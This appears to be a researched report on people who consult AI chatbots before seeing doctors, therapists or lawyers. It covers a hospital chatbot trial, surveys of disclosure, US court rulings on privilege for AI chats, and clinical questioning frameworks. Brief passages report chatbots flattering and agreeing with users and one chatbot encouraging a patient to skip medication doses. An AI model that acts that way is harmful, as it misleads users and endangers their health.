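The figures for the most open doctors are also uncertain. These doctors seem to have handled only about a fifth of the visits, judging by how the two groups' effects average out. If 17% of their patients used the chatbot, as in the whole sample, a drop of 10 points would mean that using it cut prescriptions by about 60 points, which is hard to believe. Perhaps more of their patients used it, or chance exaggerated the difference. The doctors also described their attitudes only after the experiment, and a month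 of seeing well-prepared patients could have made some of them more open.

The drop in prescriptions for Traditional Chinese Medicine came almost entirely from doctors who, in the months before the experiment, had prescribed more of it than most colleagues in their department. Antibiotic prescriptions followed the same pattern.

### Less satisfied patients, better-prepared patients

The link seems to have slightly worsened how patients felt about their visits. Chen and colleagues surveyed patients on the day of the visit or the day after. Among those with the link, 83.3% were very satisfied, compared with about 86% of those without it, and 84.5% intended to fully follow the doctor's advice, compared with 90%. Patients with the link were also slightly less likely to say that communication had gone very smoothly. Adjusted for the doctor and the patient's characteristics, the gap in intended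 compliance is about 4 points and unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for a difference in communication is weaker, and the gap in satisfaction could well be due to chance.

Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and the rate was lower among those with the link (11.0%) than among the exposed doctors' other patients (13.5%). Satisfied patients with the link may have been less inclined to reply, for instance. The difference in response rates probably doesn't explain the whole gap in intended compliance. If patients with the link had answered at the same rate as the others, roughly 150 more of them would have replied, and even if all 150 had intended to comply fully, the share intending to do so would have risen only to about 87%. But respondents in the two groups could still differ in other ways.

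Patients' behavior after the visit gives less cause for concern. Hospital records show no difference in how many bought the medicines their doctor prescribed or completed the tests. But the records can't show whether patients who had doubts took the medicines they bought.

Exposed doctors had a better impression of the visits than unexposed doctors, except on patient compliance. They more often reported that patients described symptoms very clearly (24.8% against 19.4%), that understanding was very good (22.9% against 19.4%) and that communication was very smooth (36.7% against 30.6%). But the share who found patients very compliant was 5.7 points lower.

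These differences involve very few doctors. The percentages for clear symptoms correspond to 27 of 109 exposed doctors and 12 of 62 unexposed ones. If the exposed doctors had answered like the unexposed ones, the 27 would have been 21, so the apparent improvement is a difference of six doctors. Fewer than one in ten of the exposed doctors' online bookings involved the chatbot, so it is even less likely to have transformed their view of their patients in general. The finding on compliance deserves somewhat more weight because patients independently reported the same thing.

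The better-prepared patients may have enjoyed the visit less because the chatbot raised their expectations. It could give a full explanation, while the doctor had only nine minutes. Poor chatbot quality was not the cause, since 84% of its users in the survey found it very helpful. Doctors may also have been less pleasant to patients who seemed to know something. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in China by Currie, Lin and Zhang (2011), in which simulated patients who showed some knowledge of antibiotics got fewer of them but were treated less courteously. Those patients disclosed only what they knew, and no AI was involved. By contrast, patients were more satisfied in two trials that gave the AI to hospital staff or built it into the hospital's own procedures.

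Lower compliance may not be specific to AI or always bad. Earlier research found that people with a doctor in the family also follow medical advice less closely, and they presumably have decent information.

### Most users said they had told the doctor

Of the survey respondents who had used the chatbot, 80.6% said they had told their doctor. In the Polish survey, only 11.9% of people who used AI before a medical visit told their doctor. Neither sample represents patients in general, but the most likely explanation for such a large difference is that the Sichuan patients got the chatbot from the hospital. Telling a doctor that you used the hospital's own tool is much easier than admitting that you checked with ChatGPT. The respondents were also willing to answer a hospital's questions, so they may have been more open with its doctors than other users were.

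The doctors' guesses are consistent with many patients telling them about their AI use. When Chen and colleagues asked how many of their patients had used AI before a visit that month, exposed doctors guessed 25.2% on average and unexposed doctors 16.2%. The 9-point difference is close to the share of exposed doctors' online bookings that involved the hospital's chatbot, 8.6% (998 of 11,666). The match is partly luck, because about a third of the hospital's patients walked in without booking and never had access to the chatbot. The doctors may also have noticed well-organised accounts of symptoms without patients mentioning AI. Still, as a group they seem to have detected a real change that nobody had told them about.

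Chen and colleagues randomised access to a chatbot and left patients free to mention it or not, so the experiment does not test hidden consultation. If most users did mention it, the results mainly describe open consultation, and suggest that patients can be less satisfied or less willing to comply even when they are open about it. The results can't show whether patients who kept quiet fared better or worse. Comparing the 80.6% with the other 19.4% wouldn't settle this, since people who tell their doctor probably trust the doctor more to begin with.

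An experiment could test the effect of telling the doctor by giving every patient the chatbot and asking a random half to mention it at the visit. Some patients would ignore the request, but the two halves would otherwise be alike on average.

### How professionals react to clients who admit using AI

Researchers have also tested how professionals react, but the most relevant completed experiments did not involve doctors, therapists or lawyers. *Offended by the algorithm* (Spassova and Palmeira, 2026) examined how advisers respond to clients who also consult AI. According to *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* (Setionago, 2026), the research consisted of four experiments with roughly 180 to 300 people each. Participants in the first had experience advising clients. In the other three, members of the public imagined working as advisers in fields such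 as travel, finance and nutrition.

In one scenario, described in Monash University's *Revealed*, participants imagined that they worked at a travel agency and had spent an hour helping a client plan a trip to North America. They then learned that the client had booked with another agent, a human for half of the participants and an AI for the rest. A few months later, the same client wanted help with a new trip. Participants were less willing to spend time on the client if the client had used the AI.

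The pattern was the same in all four experiments. Advisers also rated clients who had consulted AI as less competent and less warm than clients who had consulted another person, and they were put off even when the client had used AI only for background information. Spassova and Palmeira attribute this to hurt professional pride, because the advisers thought AI was far inferior to them and resented the comparison. Spassova concludes that for now, clients are better off not telling their advisers, especially new ones, that they have consulted AI.

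Advice to hide an AI consultation works badly in medicine, where a doctor may prescribe the wrong dose because of something the patient left out. It may be sound for someone booking a holiday, since the travel agent loses nothing by not knowing and the client avoids a cooler reception. A patient who fears offending the doctor can still share the information without saying it came from an AI.

The scenarios also differ from a medical visit in ways that probably made the reaction stronger. The imagined travel agent had lost a sale, but a doctor usually loses no income when a patient asks ChatGPT about a rash. The travel experiment also compared an AI with a human rival, so it can't show how participants would have reacted to a client who mentioned neither. TechRadar nevertheless told readers in its headline on the story never to fact-check their doctor with ChatGPT.

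Surveys suggest that doctors are more relaxed about patients using AI, or at least that their patients think so. Of the 524 people in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* who had discussed AI information about their symptoms with a doctor, 58.2% described the doctor's reaction as positive and collaborative, 24.4% as neutral, 5.7% as dismissive and 2.7% as defensive. These people had chosen to speak up, though, and patients with a short-tempered doctor may have kept quiet. Doctors themselves are more divided. Among 393 physicians in *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient*, 40.5% agreed that AI tools have a positive influence on the relationship with patients and 29.2% disagreed.

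Two registered field experiments could give a better answer, because they measure what doctors do rather than what they say. *Physician Responses to Patient Use of Generative AI for Self-Diagnosis* (Burtch, 2026) has AI-simulated patients consult at least 288 doctors online. Some of the patients open with a diagnosis from an AI, some with a suggestion from a friend of a friend, and some with neither. Comparing the first two groups should show whether naming an AI matters, beyond the effect of the patient arriving with an idea. Burtch and his co-investigators are measuring whether the doctors reach the right diagnosis, whether they recommend the right care, and how long they take to reply.

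*The Impact of AI on Professional Decision-Making* (Miao and Wang, 2025) is a planned experiment in which trained actors will make 500 visits to an ordinary hospital clinic, presenting common conditions such as high blood pressure. In 200 visits the actor mentions an AI's advice before the doctor's initial consultation, in another 200 only afterwards, and in the last 100 not at all. Some of the advice is good and some is questionable. The comparison should help show when patients ought to mention AI advice. A doctor who hears it first might be swayed by it, while one who hears it after giving an opinion might feel that the patient is checking up on her. The experiment is due to run until the end of 2026, and neither registration reports any results.

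### When the professional admits using AI

People also think less of doctors who use AI. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which 1,276 US adults rated a fictional doctor. Some read that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Any mention of AI lowered the ratings for competence, trustworthiness and empathy. Trustworthiness, for instance, fell from 3.88 to between 3.61 and 3.66. Willingness to make an appointment fell further, from 3.61 to 3.32 when the doctor used AI only for administration and to about 3.15 when the doctor used it for diagnosis or treatment.

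The drops are small, and participants were judging a doctor they didn't know and couldn't find out whether AI made the doctor any better. Someone who has seen the same doctor for ten years might hardly care about the AI use. But participants rated the doctor lower even for using AI on paperwork. Like some patients, some doctors may conclude that it is safer not to mention their AI use.

*Are you an AI?* (2026) examined crisis counselling conversations in which clients suspected that their counsellor was using AI. Outcomes were markedly better when counsellors acknowledged the doubt and reassured the client than when they avoided the subject. The counsellors chose how to respond, so the difference may reflect their skill if more skilled counsellors were more likely to answer the question. Reassuring a client is also easier when the counsellor can honestly say that no AI is involved.

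## Court rulings and lawyers' reports on clients who consult AI

A patient who tells her doctor she consulted a chatbot risks little more than disapproval, but a legal client also has an opponent who may have a right to read what she typed. The rules described here are American. Canadian Lawyer's *AI, privilege and litigation strategy* (2026) treats two of the American rulings as early lessons for lawyers in Canada and Québec, where courts could decide differently.

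### How a chat can reach the other side

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Either side can also send a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence, to an outsider such as an AI company. In a criminal case, investigators can seize documents with a search warrant. A client who has discussed her dispute with a chatbot therefore needs a legal ground to withhold the conversation.

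One possible ground is the privilege that protects her confidential communications with her lawyer. Another is work product, or material prepared for a lawsuit, such as notes on what to argue. She can lose the privilege by telling any outsider what her lawyer advised, but she usually loses work product protection only by showing the material to her opponent or making it much more likely that the opponent will get it.

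Opponents in a lawsuit want these conversations because people tell a chatbot what they are trying to do and why. Changhan Kim, chief executive of the South Korean games company Krafton, wanted to get out of a costly deal to buy another studio. Gioino (2026), in *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million bonus*, reports that he consulted ChatGPT instead of his lawyers. The dispute reached a Delaware court, where Krafton lost. Levine and Medina (2026), in *The CEO's Chatbot History at Trial*, report that the judge used Kim's questions, and his decision to follow the chatbot's advice, to establish his motive and to find that the company's stated reasons were a pretext.

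### United States v. Heppner

Bradley Heppner, a company executive, knew in 2025 that he was the target of a federal fraud investigation. He discussed the case with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, though his lawyers had not suggested it. He typed in some of what his lawyers had told him and produced reports on the facts and arguments he might use in his defence. In November, FBI agents arrested him, searched his home and took about 31 documents recording these conversations. The indictment accused him of defrauding investors of more than $150 million.

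Heppner's lawyers argued that the documents were privileged because he had put information from his lawyers into Claude, had made the documents in order to talk to his lawyers, and had later shared the contents with them. The prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until a judge had decided. Judge Rakoff of the Southern District of New York, the federal court in Manhattan, ruled for the prosecutors in *United States v. Heppner* on 10 February and published his reasons a week later (Rakoff, 2026).

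Privilege covers a communication only if it is between a client and a lawyer, the client intends to keep it confidential and does so, and its purpose is to get or give legal advice. Rakoff found at least two of these elements missing, and perhaps all three.

Rakoff thought the fact that Claude is not a lawyer was enough to defeat the claim. Privilege, in his view, requires a trusting relationship with a human being, such as a licensed lawyer who owes the client duties and can be disciplined for breaking them. Some commentators had argued that using a chatbot is more like using a cloud word processor than talking to somebody. He replied that using a cloud word processor is not in itself privileged.

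The conversations were also not confidential. Under the February 2025 privacy policy that Rakoff cited, Anthropic collected users' prompts and Claude's replies and used them for training. The company could also disclose data to third parties, including government regulators, and could do so in connection with litigation even without a subpoena. This part of the ruling depends on one product's terms, and a contract that forbade such uses might lead to a different result.

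Rakoff found the purpose of the conversations harder to decide, since the lawyers said that Heppner had used Claude so that he could talk to them. But they had not told him to use it, so the question for Rakoff was whether he had wanted legal advice from Claude itself. Claude disclaims giving legal advice, and when the prosecutors asked whether it could, it replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one. That recommendation, which normally protects the user, thus helped the prosecution. This is the least convincing part of the ruling, because a reply to prosecutors doesn't show what Claude told Heppner, let alone what he wanted from it.

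Giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. A document that was not privileged when the client made it does not become privileged when the client gives it to a lawyer, because otherwise anyone could keep a damaging document from being disclosed by sending it to one.

The work product claim failed because Heppner's lawyers had neither written the documents nor asked for them. Rakoff was willing to assume that Heppner had prepared the documents because he expected a prosecution, but the federal appeals court for New York has repeatedly said that the doctrine's purpose is to protect lawyers' thinking. Heppner's lawyers also conceded that the documents did not reflect their strategy at the time. Heppner cited a criminal procedure rule that shields a defendant's own documents from discovery, but it did not apply because agents had seized these with a warrant.

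Rakoff wrote in a footnote that even if the information from Heppner's lawyers had been privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, as he would have by sharing it with any other third party. The law firm King & Spalding thinks this footnote may be the most significant part of the ruling. Many people who ask a chatbot about a case will want to mention what their lawyer thinks.

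Rakoff left open what would have happened if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude. He wrote that Claude might then arguably have worked like a skilled professional acting as the lawyers' agent, a reference to *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 case that extended privilege to an accountant who was helping a lawyer advise a client. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* warns that the lawyer's direction would have to be genuine and documented, and that labelling a client's own research "for counsel" afterwards would not work. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists other open questions, including whether a non-public AI tool or a different privacy policy would change the result.

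It is unclear whether Heppner hid his use of Claude from his lawyers. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) says he used it without telling them, but the court wrote only that they did not direct him to use it and that he later shared the documents with them. Privilege might have applied if he had asked his lawyers before using Claude, but telling them afterward, however promptly, would have been too late.

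### Rulings that protected such chats

On the day that Rakoff ruled against Heppner, a federal judge in Michigan refused to let a company see a woman's AI conversations. Sohyon Warner was representing herself in an employment case after her lawyers withdrew, and the company asked for everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, denied the request because the deadline for discovery had passed. He added that he would have denied it anyway, because the federal rule for civil cases protects material that a "party or its representative" prepares for a lawsuit, and Warner was a party.

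The company argued that she had given up any protection by using ChatGPT. Patti answered that a litigant waives work-product protection by disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands, and that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons". The second point is easier to dispute, but even if ChatGPT or its developer counts as a third party, it is not Warner's adversary.

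In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, a federal case in Colorado, Dominguez Braswell (2026) agreed with Patti but set limits. Archie Morgan, also representing himself, was suing over discrimination at work and did not want to name the AI he used. The judge held that his preparation with AI could be work product. But she ordered him to name the tool, because he had not explained how doing so would reveal his thinking and he appeared to have already given it some of the company's confidential information. She also barred both sides from putting such information into mainstream chatbots.

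In June, two state courts protected litigants' chats within a day of each other. In *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court privately reviewed the ChatGPT conversations before ruling, according to Foley's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). He held that they could qualify as work product even though a non-lawyer wrote them. Lee and colleagues report that he still ordered the release of pages that were not really preparation for the lawsuit. The litigant also had to list every document obtained in discovery that had been entered into ChatGPT.

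In *Assini v Hayward*, a New York case, Fischer (2026) quashed a subpoena sent directly to OpenAI, finding the Colorado reasoning persuasive. The plaintiffs wanted the prompts, uploads and replies that a self-represented defendant, John Recchio, had used to write his court papers, along with any that mentioned the plaintiffs or the dispute. Under New York law, an opponent can overcome the protection Fischer applied by showing a substantial need for the material and that getting the equivalent elsewhere would cause undue hardship.

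| Case | Court, 2026 | Who had used the AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Warner* | Federal, Michigan, 10 February | Civil plaintiff without a lawyer | Protected as work product |
| *Heppner* | Federal, New York, 10 February | Criminal defendant with lawyers | Not protected |
| *Morgan* | Federal, Colorado, 30 March | Civil plaintiff without a lawyer | Protected, but he had to name the tool |
| *Tate* | State, Texas, 3 June | Civil litigant with lawyers | Protected, except for some pages |
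| *Assini* | State, New York, 4 June | Civil defendant without a lawyer | Protected; subpoena to OpenAI quashed |

Lee and colleagues call *Heppner* the lone outlier. They write that all four civil rulings distinguish it because Heppner acted apart from his lawyers, a separation they think does not exist in ordinary civil litigation. The rulings differ more than this account suggests. Patti's order does not mention *Heppner* and came out a week before the written reasons in that case. In *Tate* the litigant had lawyers, and ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* reports that Dorfman expressly disagreed with Rakoff.

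Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the rules. The federal civil rule protects a party's own preparation, and the Texas rule protects material prepared "by or for a party". But the difference between civil and criminal cases may not explain all of it, because Rakoff reached his conclusion by rejecting an earlier civil ruling from his own court, *Shih v. Petal Card*, which had protected material a client prepared without a lawyer's direction. A civil litigant in Manhattan who has a lawyer but uses a chatbot on their own therefore can't be sure the chats will be protected. All five rulings are trial-court decisions, so none binds judges in other states.

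The four favourable rulings also rest on work product, not privilege, so they don't cover someone who asks a chatbot whether to sign a contract when nobody expects a lawsuit.

Whether a court protects AI prompts also depends on who wrote them. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, according to ACEDS, the court ordered an expert witness to disclose how they had used AI, including their prompts. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), by contrast, lawyers had tested ChatGPT before filing a copyright suit. The court protected the prompts they had not relied on in their complaint because these could reveal the lawyers' strategy, according to the National Law Review.

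A December ruling in Kansas, *Airbnb v. Tillman*, concerned a self-represented defendant who had given an AI agent, OpenAI's Codex, access to a folder on his computer containing Airbnb's confidential documents. The defendant, Alan Tillman, argued that he had not uploaded anything because the files stayed on his drive. According to Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, the judge found that he had broken the protective order, which restricted the use of confidential documents and required him to certify certain safeguards in writing before using AI on them. The case was not about privilege, but it suggests that not having pasted in a document may be a poor defence when an agent can open the file.

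### The case for wider protection

Dominguez Braswell makes the fullest argument from fairness. People without lawyers must act as both party and advocate, and courts hold them to the same standards as everyone else. AI may make this double role manageable for the first time. If the other side could read every prompt, these litigants would have to choose between getting help and keeping their plans private, while a company's lawyers could discuss strategy in confidence. She draws on a 2022 law review article by Jennifer Gundlach and Zeus Smith, who argue that the wording of the federal rule covers people who never hire a lawyer. According to the New England Biz Law Update (2026), a number of courts have reached the same conclusion about self-represented litigants.

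She also rejects the idea that people lose all privacy when a company can see their data. Google holds millions of people's emails, and courts have not treated those people as having given up their privacy. She thinks chatbot users may have an even better claim, because chatbots encourage users to be candid and simulate empathy, and people often don't understand what happens to the information they share. That explains why users expect privacy, but an expectation based on misunderstanding the terms is a weaker basis for a legal right than a company's promise to keep the data secret.

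Some lawyers would go further and treat AI as a tool throughout privilege law. Quinn Emanuel's *A Tool-Based Framework* (2026) uses this approach to fit AI platforms into existing doctrine. The firm represented Heppner, so it has an interest in the question.

The reply is that privilege protects certain kinds of relationship, and a user's relationship with a chatbot is not one of them. Rakoff quotes the law professor Ira Robbins, who argued in *Against an AI Privilege* (2025) that recognised privileges depend on trust between people. *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, an article on the website of the NDNY FCBA, a federal bar association in New York, defends Rakoff's result by comparing the AI to someone the user talks to. The comparison has some force, because a chatbot may supply the whole argument, while a notebook holds only what its owner writes in it.

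A new privilege for AI conversations would also hide evidence that other people need. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot how to get rid of a tenant who keeps complaining about the heating, then evicts her, claiming he needs to renovate. The tenant may be poorer than he is, and his chat could be the best evidence of his real reason. The chief executive's questions to ChatGPT were much the same kind of evidence in *Krafton*.

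Work-product protection is a better answer for people already in a dispute because it lets them prepare in private, though a judge can set it aside when the other side badly needs the material. It doesn't cover a landlord's plans before he expects a lawsuit, or a tenant who wants to know whether to sign a lease and can't afford a lawyer. Nobody has found an easy way to help the tenant without also helping the landlord.

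If Rakoff's ruling is right about clients with lawyers and Dominguez Braswell's is right about people without them, a client who consults AI without telling her lawyer may have less protection than someone who has no lawyer.

### What lawyers report, and whose advice people follow

Lawyers' accounts of clients who use AI show what some lawyers have noticed, not how common such use is. National Law Review's *Privileged or Public?* (2026) says that clients put legal questions directly to AI to reduce costs, and that privacy concerns did little to deter them while the risk was theoretical. According to Brodsky's column *ChatGPT and attorney client privilege* (2026), Maryland lawyers' main concern is confidentiality.

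Heppner's lawyers told Rakoff that the documents Heppner had prepared with AI had affected their strategy, which suggests they found something useful in them. Good preparation of this kind may save a lawyer time, but somebody has to check it. Checking 31 documents at half an hour each would take more than 15 hours, and a client who had used AI to save money might not expect to be billed for that time.

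Opposing lawyers also complain of extra work. In *Assini*, the plaintiffs' lawyers accused Recchio of a "campaign of harassing communications and frivolous filings" and asked for their fees. Fischer refused to award them, but warned Recchio that his use of AI was frustrating the litigation and that he could face sanctions if he broke the court's rules on it. In *Warner*, however, Judge Patti thought the company's lawyers had spent far too much time questioning Warner about AI, and wrote that their preoccupation with it "needs to abate".

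A client who compares a lawyer's advice with a chatbot's may well prefer the chatbot's. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 288 people who had no legal training. Participants were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on advice from lawyers when they did not know the source, and about equally willing when they did. In the third experiment, participants told the two apart somewhat better than chance, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

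Participants judged written answers to other people's problems, and none of them had a lawyer they had worked with for months. Their willingness to follow the advice doesn't show that it was correct. Still, the finding means lawyers can't assume that clients will trust an answer more because it came from a lawyer. The comparison is even less fair to the lawyer when the client has already shown the chatbot that she hopes for a different answer, since chatbots tend to agree with their users.

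### A client pastes her lawyer's memo into a chatbot

In an invented example, a woman is suing her former employer in a US federal court because she believes it fired her for reporting safety problems. Her lawyer writes in a memo that her claim is strong, that an angry email she sent to her manager will hurt her case, and that she should accept any offer above $60,000. She had hoped for more, so she pastes the whole memo into a free chatbot account and asks whether her lawyer is being too cautious. The chatbot replies that similar cases have settled for $150,000 and that she could hold out.

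Her position on the angry email has not changed. The employer already has it, and she could never have made it secret by discussing it with a lawyer.

Her question and the chatbot's reply are probably not privileged, for the reasons Rakoff gave. They may still be work product, because she is a party to a civil case and wrote to the chatbot about that case. *Warner* and *Morgan* support that claim, although both involved people without lawyers. *Tate* is closer to her situation, but it applied Texas law.

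The memo is the most valuable thing she pasted. It was privileged when her lawyer sent it, but under Rakoff's footnote she may have waived that privilege by pasting it. The law firm Duane Morris (2026) warns that the waiver could extend to the underlying lawyer-client communications, so the employer might also ask for emails in which the lawyer gave the same advice. The memo is also work product, because the lawyer wrote it for a lawsuit. Under Patti's reasoning, pasting it into a chatbot would not end that protection, because the chatbot's owner is not her opponent.

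The employer will therefore probably not get the memo. But if it does, it will know that she has been advised to accept $60,000, and it will have little reason to offer $150,000. The risk of disclosure would be greater if the memo had been about a business deal with no lawsuit in prospect, because she would have no work product protection. If the memo quotes the employer's confidential documents, pasting them into a public chatbot could also break a protective order, even if nobody else ever reads them.

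She should tell her lawyer soon that she consulted a chatbot, because the legal risk comes from having shared the memo with it. If she asks only "Why not hold out for $150,000?", her lawyer can answer the question but will not know that she shared the memo. A patient, by contrast, can often tell her doctor all that matters without mentioning a chatbot.

Once the lawyer knows, she can find out what her client pasted, which product the client used and what its terms allow. She can tell her client to stop, and can claim protection for the chat before anybody on the other side reads it. Heppner's lawyers knew about the documents, so they could get the prosecutors to set them aside until the judge ruled, although the ruling went against them. The employer's lawyers may also question the client under oath about her use of AI, as the company's lawyers did in *Warner*, and her own lawyer should know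 about it before then.

The lawyer can also address the $150,000 figure. The chatbot may have relied on cases with more favorable facts, or the lawyer may have been too cautious. If more work with AI would help, the lawyer can direct it and put her instructions in writing, which might bring it within the exception Rakoff left open. Lee and colleagues recommend using confidential material only in business versions of AI tools whose providers are contractually barred from training on it or disclosing it.

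Telling her lawyer can't reverse a waiver that has already happened, but that conversation is privileged as long as she has it in private and to get legal advice. If she instead tells a friend or asks the chatbot what to do about having pasted the memo, that conversation isn't privileged. The friend might have to testify about it, and the chat would add to the record.

What a client tells a therapist may have to be disclosed if the client's health is part of the case. In the same order that protected Warner's AI materials, Patti required her to sign releases for her records from two therapists and a doctor. A client in her position can tell her therapist that she has been asking a chatbot about the lawsuit at night and losing sleep over it, without repeating her lawyer's advice.

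Deleting an AI chat could turn a small problem into a serious one. People in a US lawsuit have a duty to keep relevant evidence, and Levine and Medina conclude from *Krafton* that companies need procedures for preserving AI conversations. If a federal judge finds that someone destroyed electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that person, or even decide the case against them. In a criminal investigation, deleting the chat could itself be a crime.

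She might also need the chat to defend herself. Dorfman read the conversations in *Tate* before deciding which pages to protect, and a judge can't do that if the conversation no longer exists. Deletion may not remove every copy, because the provider may keep its own for a time and she may have saved the text elsewhere. She should leave the chat where it is, turn off any automatic deletion and let her lawyer decide what to do with it.

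## Questions and tools that bring AI use into the open

The client who pasted her lawyer's memo into a chatbot had to bring it up herself, because her lawyer had no particular reason to ask. Professionals can make disclosure easier by asking every client whether they have used AI. Software can also help, either by preparing the client for an appointment or by sending the conversation to the professional. Researchers have tried both kinds of software with real patients, but nobody seems to have tested whether asking works.

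### How to ask

*Patients use AI-clinicians should ask how* (Saba and Weeks, 2026) advises mental health clinicians to ask about AI as routinely as they ask about sleep, exercise and alcohol. In an NPR report republished by Michigan Public, Saba described how the conversation might go. The therapist first normalises the behaviour by saying that many people now use tools like ChatGPT for emotional support, then asks whether the client has tried it. If so, the therapist asks what was helpful before asking whether anything was unhelpful, and offers to explain risks such as AI companies training their models on private conversations. The therapist also invites the client to bring the conversations to therapy. Kahlon and colleagues recommend the same order and advise clinicians to raise the subject again at later visits.

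Asking about benefits first makes sense because a client who expects disapproval will probably hear an opening question about problems as the start of a lecture. The answer can also be useful. For example, a therapist can learn that a client is awake at three in the morning if she says the best thing about the chatbot is that it replies at that hour.

The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) strongly recommends that people tell their health providers which AI tools they use, so that providers can spot guidance that is unsafe or conflicts with the treatment plan. It also asks clinicians to raise the subject themselves, agree with clients on safer ways to use the tools, and check regularly what guidance the tools have given them.

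The association also lists hiding chatbot use as a sign of over-reliance. Someone who hides a chatbot from her whole family may well depend on it too much. But most of the Polish patients who didn't tell their doctor feared a bad reaction, which is a different problem. A therapist who treats secrecy as a symptom gives clients another reason not to mention their chatbot use.

Tom Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, told NPR that talking to a chatbot about one's mental health is "the opposite of therapy". Chatbots affirm and flatter, he said, while therapy is meant to challenge people and help them change. But he thinks the two could work together, for instance if a client uses a chatbot to vent about daily life or to decide which topics to bring to a session. However, a client who chooses topics with a flattering chatbot may drop the ones on which a therapist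 would challenge her, so the therapist could ask what she discussed with the chatbot and then decided not to bring up.

Insel gives suicidal thoughts as an example of something a client may tell only a chatbot. Asking about AI use might bring them up, but it does not replace asking about suicide directly.

### After the client says yes

A client who says she uses ChatGPT has disclosed only which tool she consults. In *How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use*, Torous reports that his team sent more than 100 clinicians a short case about a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. The man had stopped going to a support group that had helped him and was spending several hours a night with a chatbot, which he said understood him better than anyone. Most of the clinicians responded with curiosity, but many did not ask how much or when he used it. Torous gives no exact figures, and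 clinicians might ask more in a real session than in a written reply.

He suggests asking how often and at what hours the client uses the chatbot, what they talk about, how the client feels afterwards, and whether the chatbot has replaced anything that used to help. He would also ask which chatbot it is and whether the client is willing to share the transcript. *How to Counsel Patients About Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* starts instead with the need the patient wants the chatbot to meet, which may suit a patient who is only thinking of using one.

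*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed set of questions. AWARE stands for AI use, why, attachment, reality and risk, and effect on functioning. Under "attachment", for example, the clinician asks what it is like when the patient can't use AI, and under "reality and risk", what role AI has played in decisions about treatment or medication. That last question might have helped the team treating the 19-year-old whose chatbot encouraged him to skip doses, though he may not have trusted them enough to answer it.

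Hudon and colleagues suggest 28 questions about AI use and a shorter guide. They do not expect clinicians to ask all 28, which would take nearly an hour at two minutes each. They say the depth should depend on the patient's problem and the time available. Their sample chart note records that the patient uses AI for one to two hours a day for emotional support and problem solving, feels understood by it but doesn't prefer it to people, and reports no resulting change in important beliefs or treatment decisions.

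Most of this advice comes from psychiatry and psychology, where the client's relationship with the chatbot may matter as much as anything it suggested. A family doctor with ten minutes might do better to focus on what the chatbot suggested. "Have you stopped, started or changed anything since we last met?" would give the invented patient with high blood pressure a reason to mention her tablets. If the doctor then asked "What made you decide that?", she might bring up the chatbot.

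### Does asking work?

Kahlon and colleagues found no validated screening questions about patients' use of AI, and no published trial seems to have tested whether asking makes patients more likely to disclose it. Hudon and colleagues say that nobody has validated AWARE either, and that researchers still need to find out whether it improves what clinicians learn.

Indirect evidence suggests that asking helps. Patients who told their doctors about complementary medicine most often said they did so because the doctor had asked, and when an oncologist in Türkiye asked cancer patients about chatbots, most said they had used one. But among the Polish patients who did not disclose, far more chose fear of the doctor's reaction as a reason than not being asked, so a doctor who asks and sounds relaxed about the answer may achieve more than a tick-box on an intake form.

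A trial would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could train a random half of the doctors in a clinic to ask patients about AI use, then contact all the patients privately after their visits to find out whether they had used AI for the problem and whether the doctor knew. They would need to hear from the patients because trained doctors would write more about AI in their notes even if they had learned nothing important. The researchers should also ask whether patients had told the doctor about any changes to their medication. Asking about AI could backfire, since a patient who denies using a chatbot at one visit may find it harder to admit at a later one.

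### A chatbot that prepares patients for the visit

Google's researchers took a different approach in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*. From November 2025 to May 2026, they offered a chatbot in the Google Health app to US adults who wanted to prepare for an appointment. It works in five steps:

1. It asks about the type of visit, the symptoms and the relevant medical history.
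2. It describes what is likely to happen, such as questions the clinician may ask or tests they may order.
3. It answers general health questions and explains medical terms, but does not diagnose.
4. It helps the user choose what to raise with the clinician.
5. It writes a "prep sheet", which it updates after every turn and which the user can copy or save.

The researchers randomly assigned one-fifth of the participants to a comparison chatbot, which used the same model with much shorter instructions and also produced a prep sheet. The rest got one of two versions of the five-step chatbot, which differed mainly in the length of their replies. The study therefore tested whether the structured conversation helped, not whether using AI was better than preparing without it.

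Right after the conversation, 73.8% of respondents who had used the five-step chatbot felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of those who had used the comparison chatbot. In the five-step group, 81.4% felt confident about what to ask, compared with 67.1% in the other group. Three primary care doctors who did not know the study's design rated a sample of the completed conversations. They judged 67.2% of the five-step conversations comprehensive at every step, compared with 50.6% of the others, and found both kinds about equally safe. But the doctors' ratings were not significantly correlated with how prepared patients felt, so patients may feel ready even after a mediocre conversation.

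The results come from a small part of the group that the researchers randomised:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Randomised | 5,960 people |
| Started a conversation | 1,656 people |
| Included in the analysis | 802 people, with 866 conversations |
| Answered the survey straight afterwards | 460 conversations |
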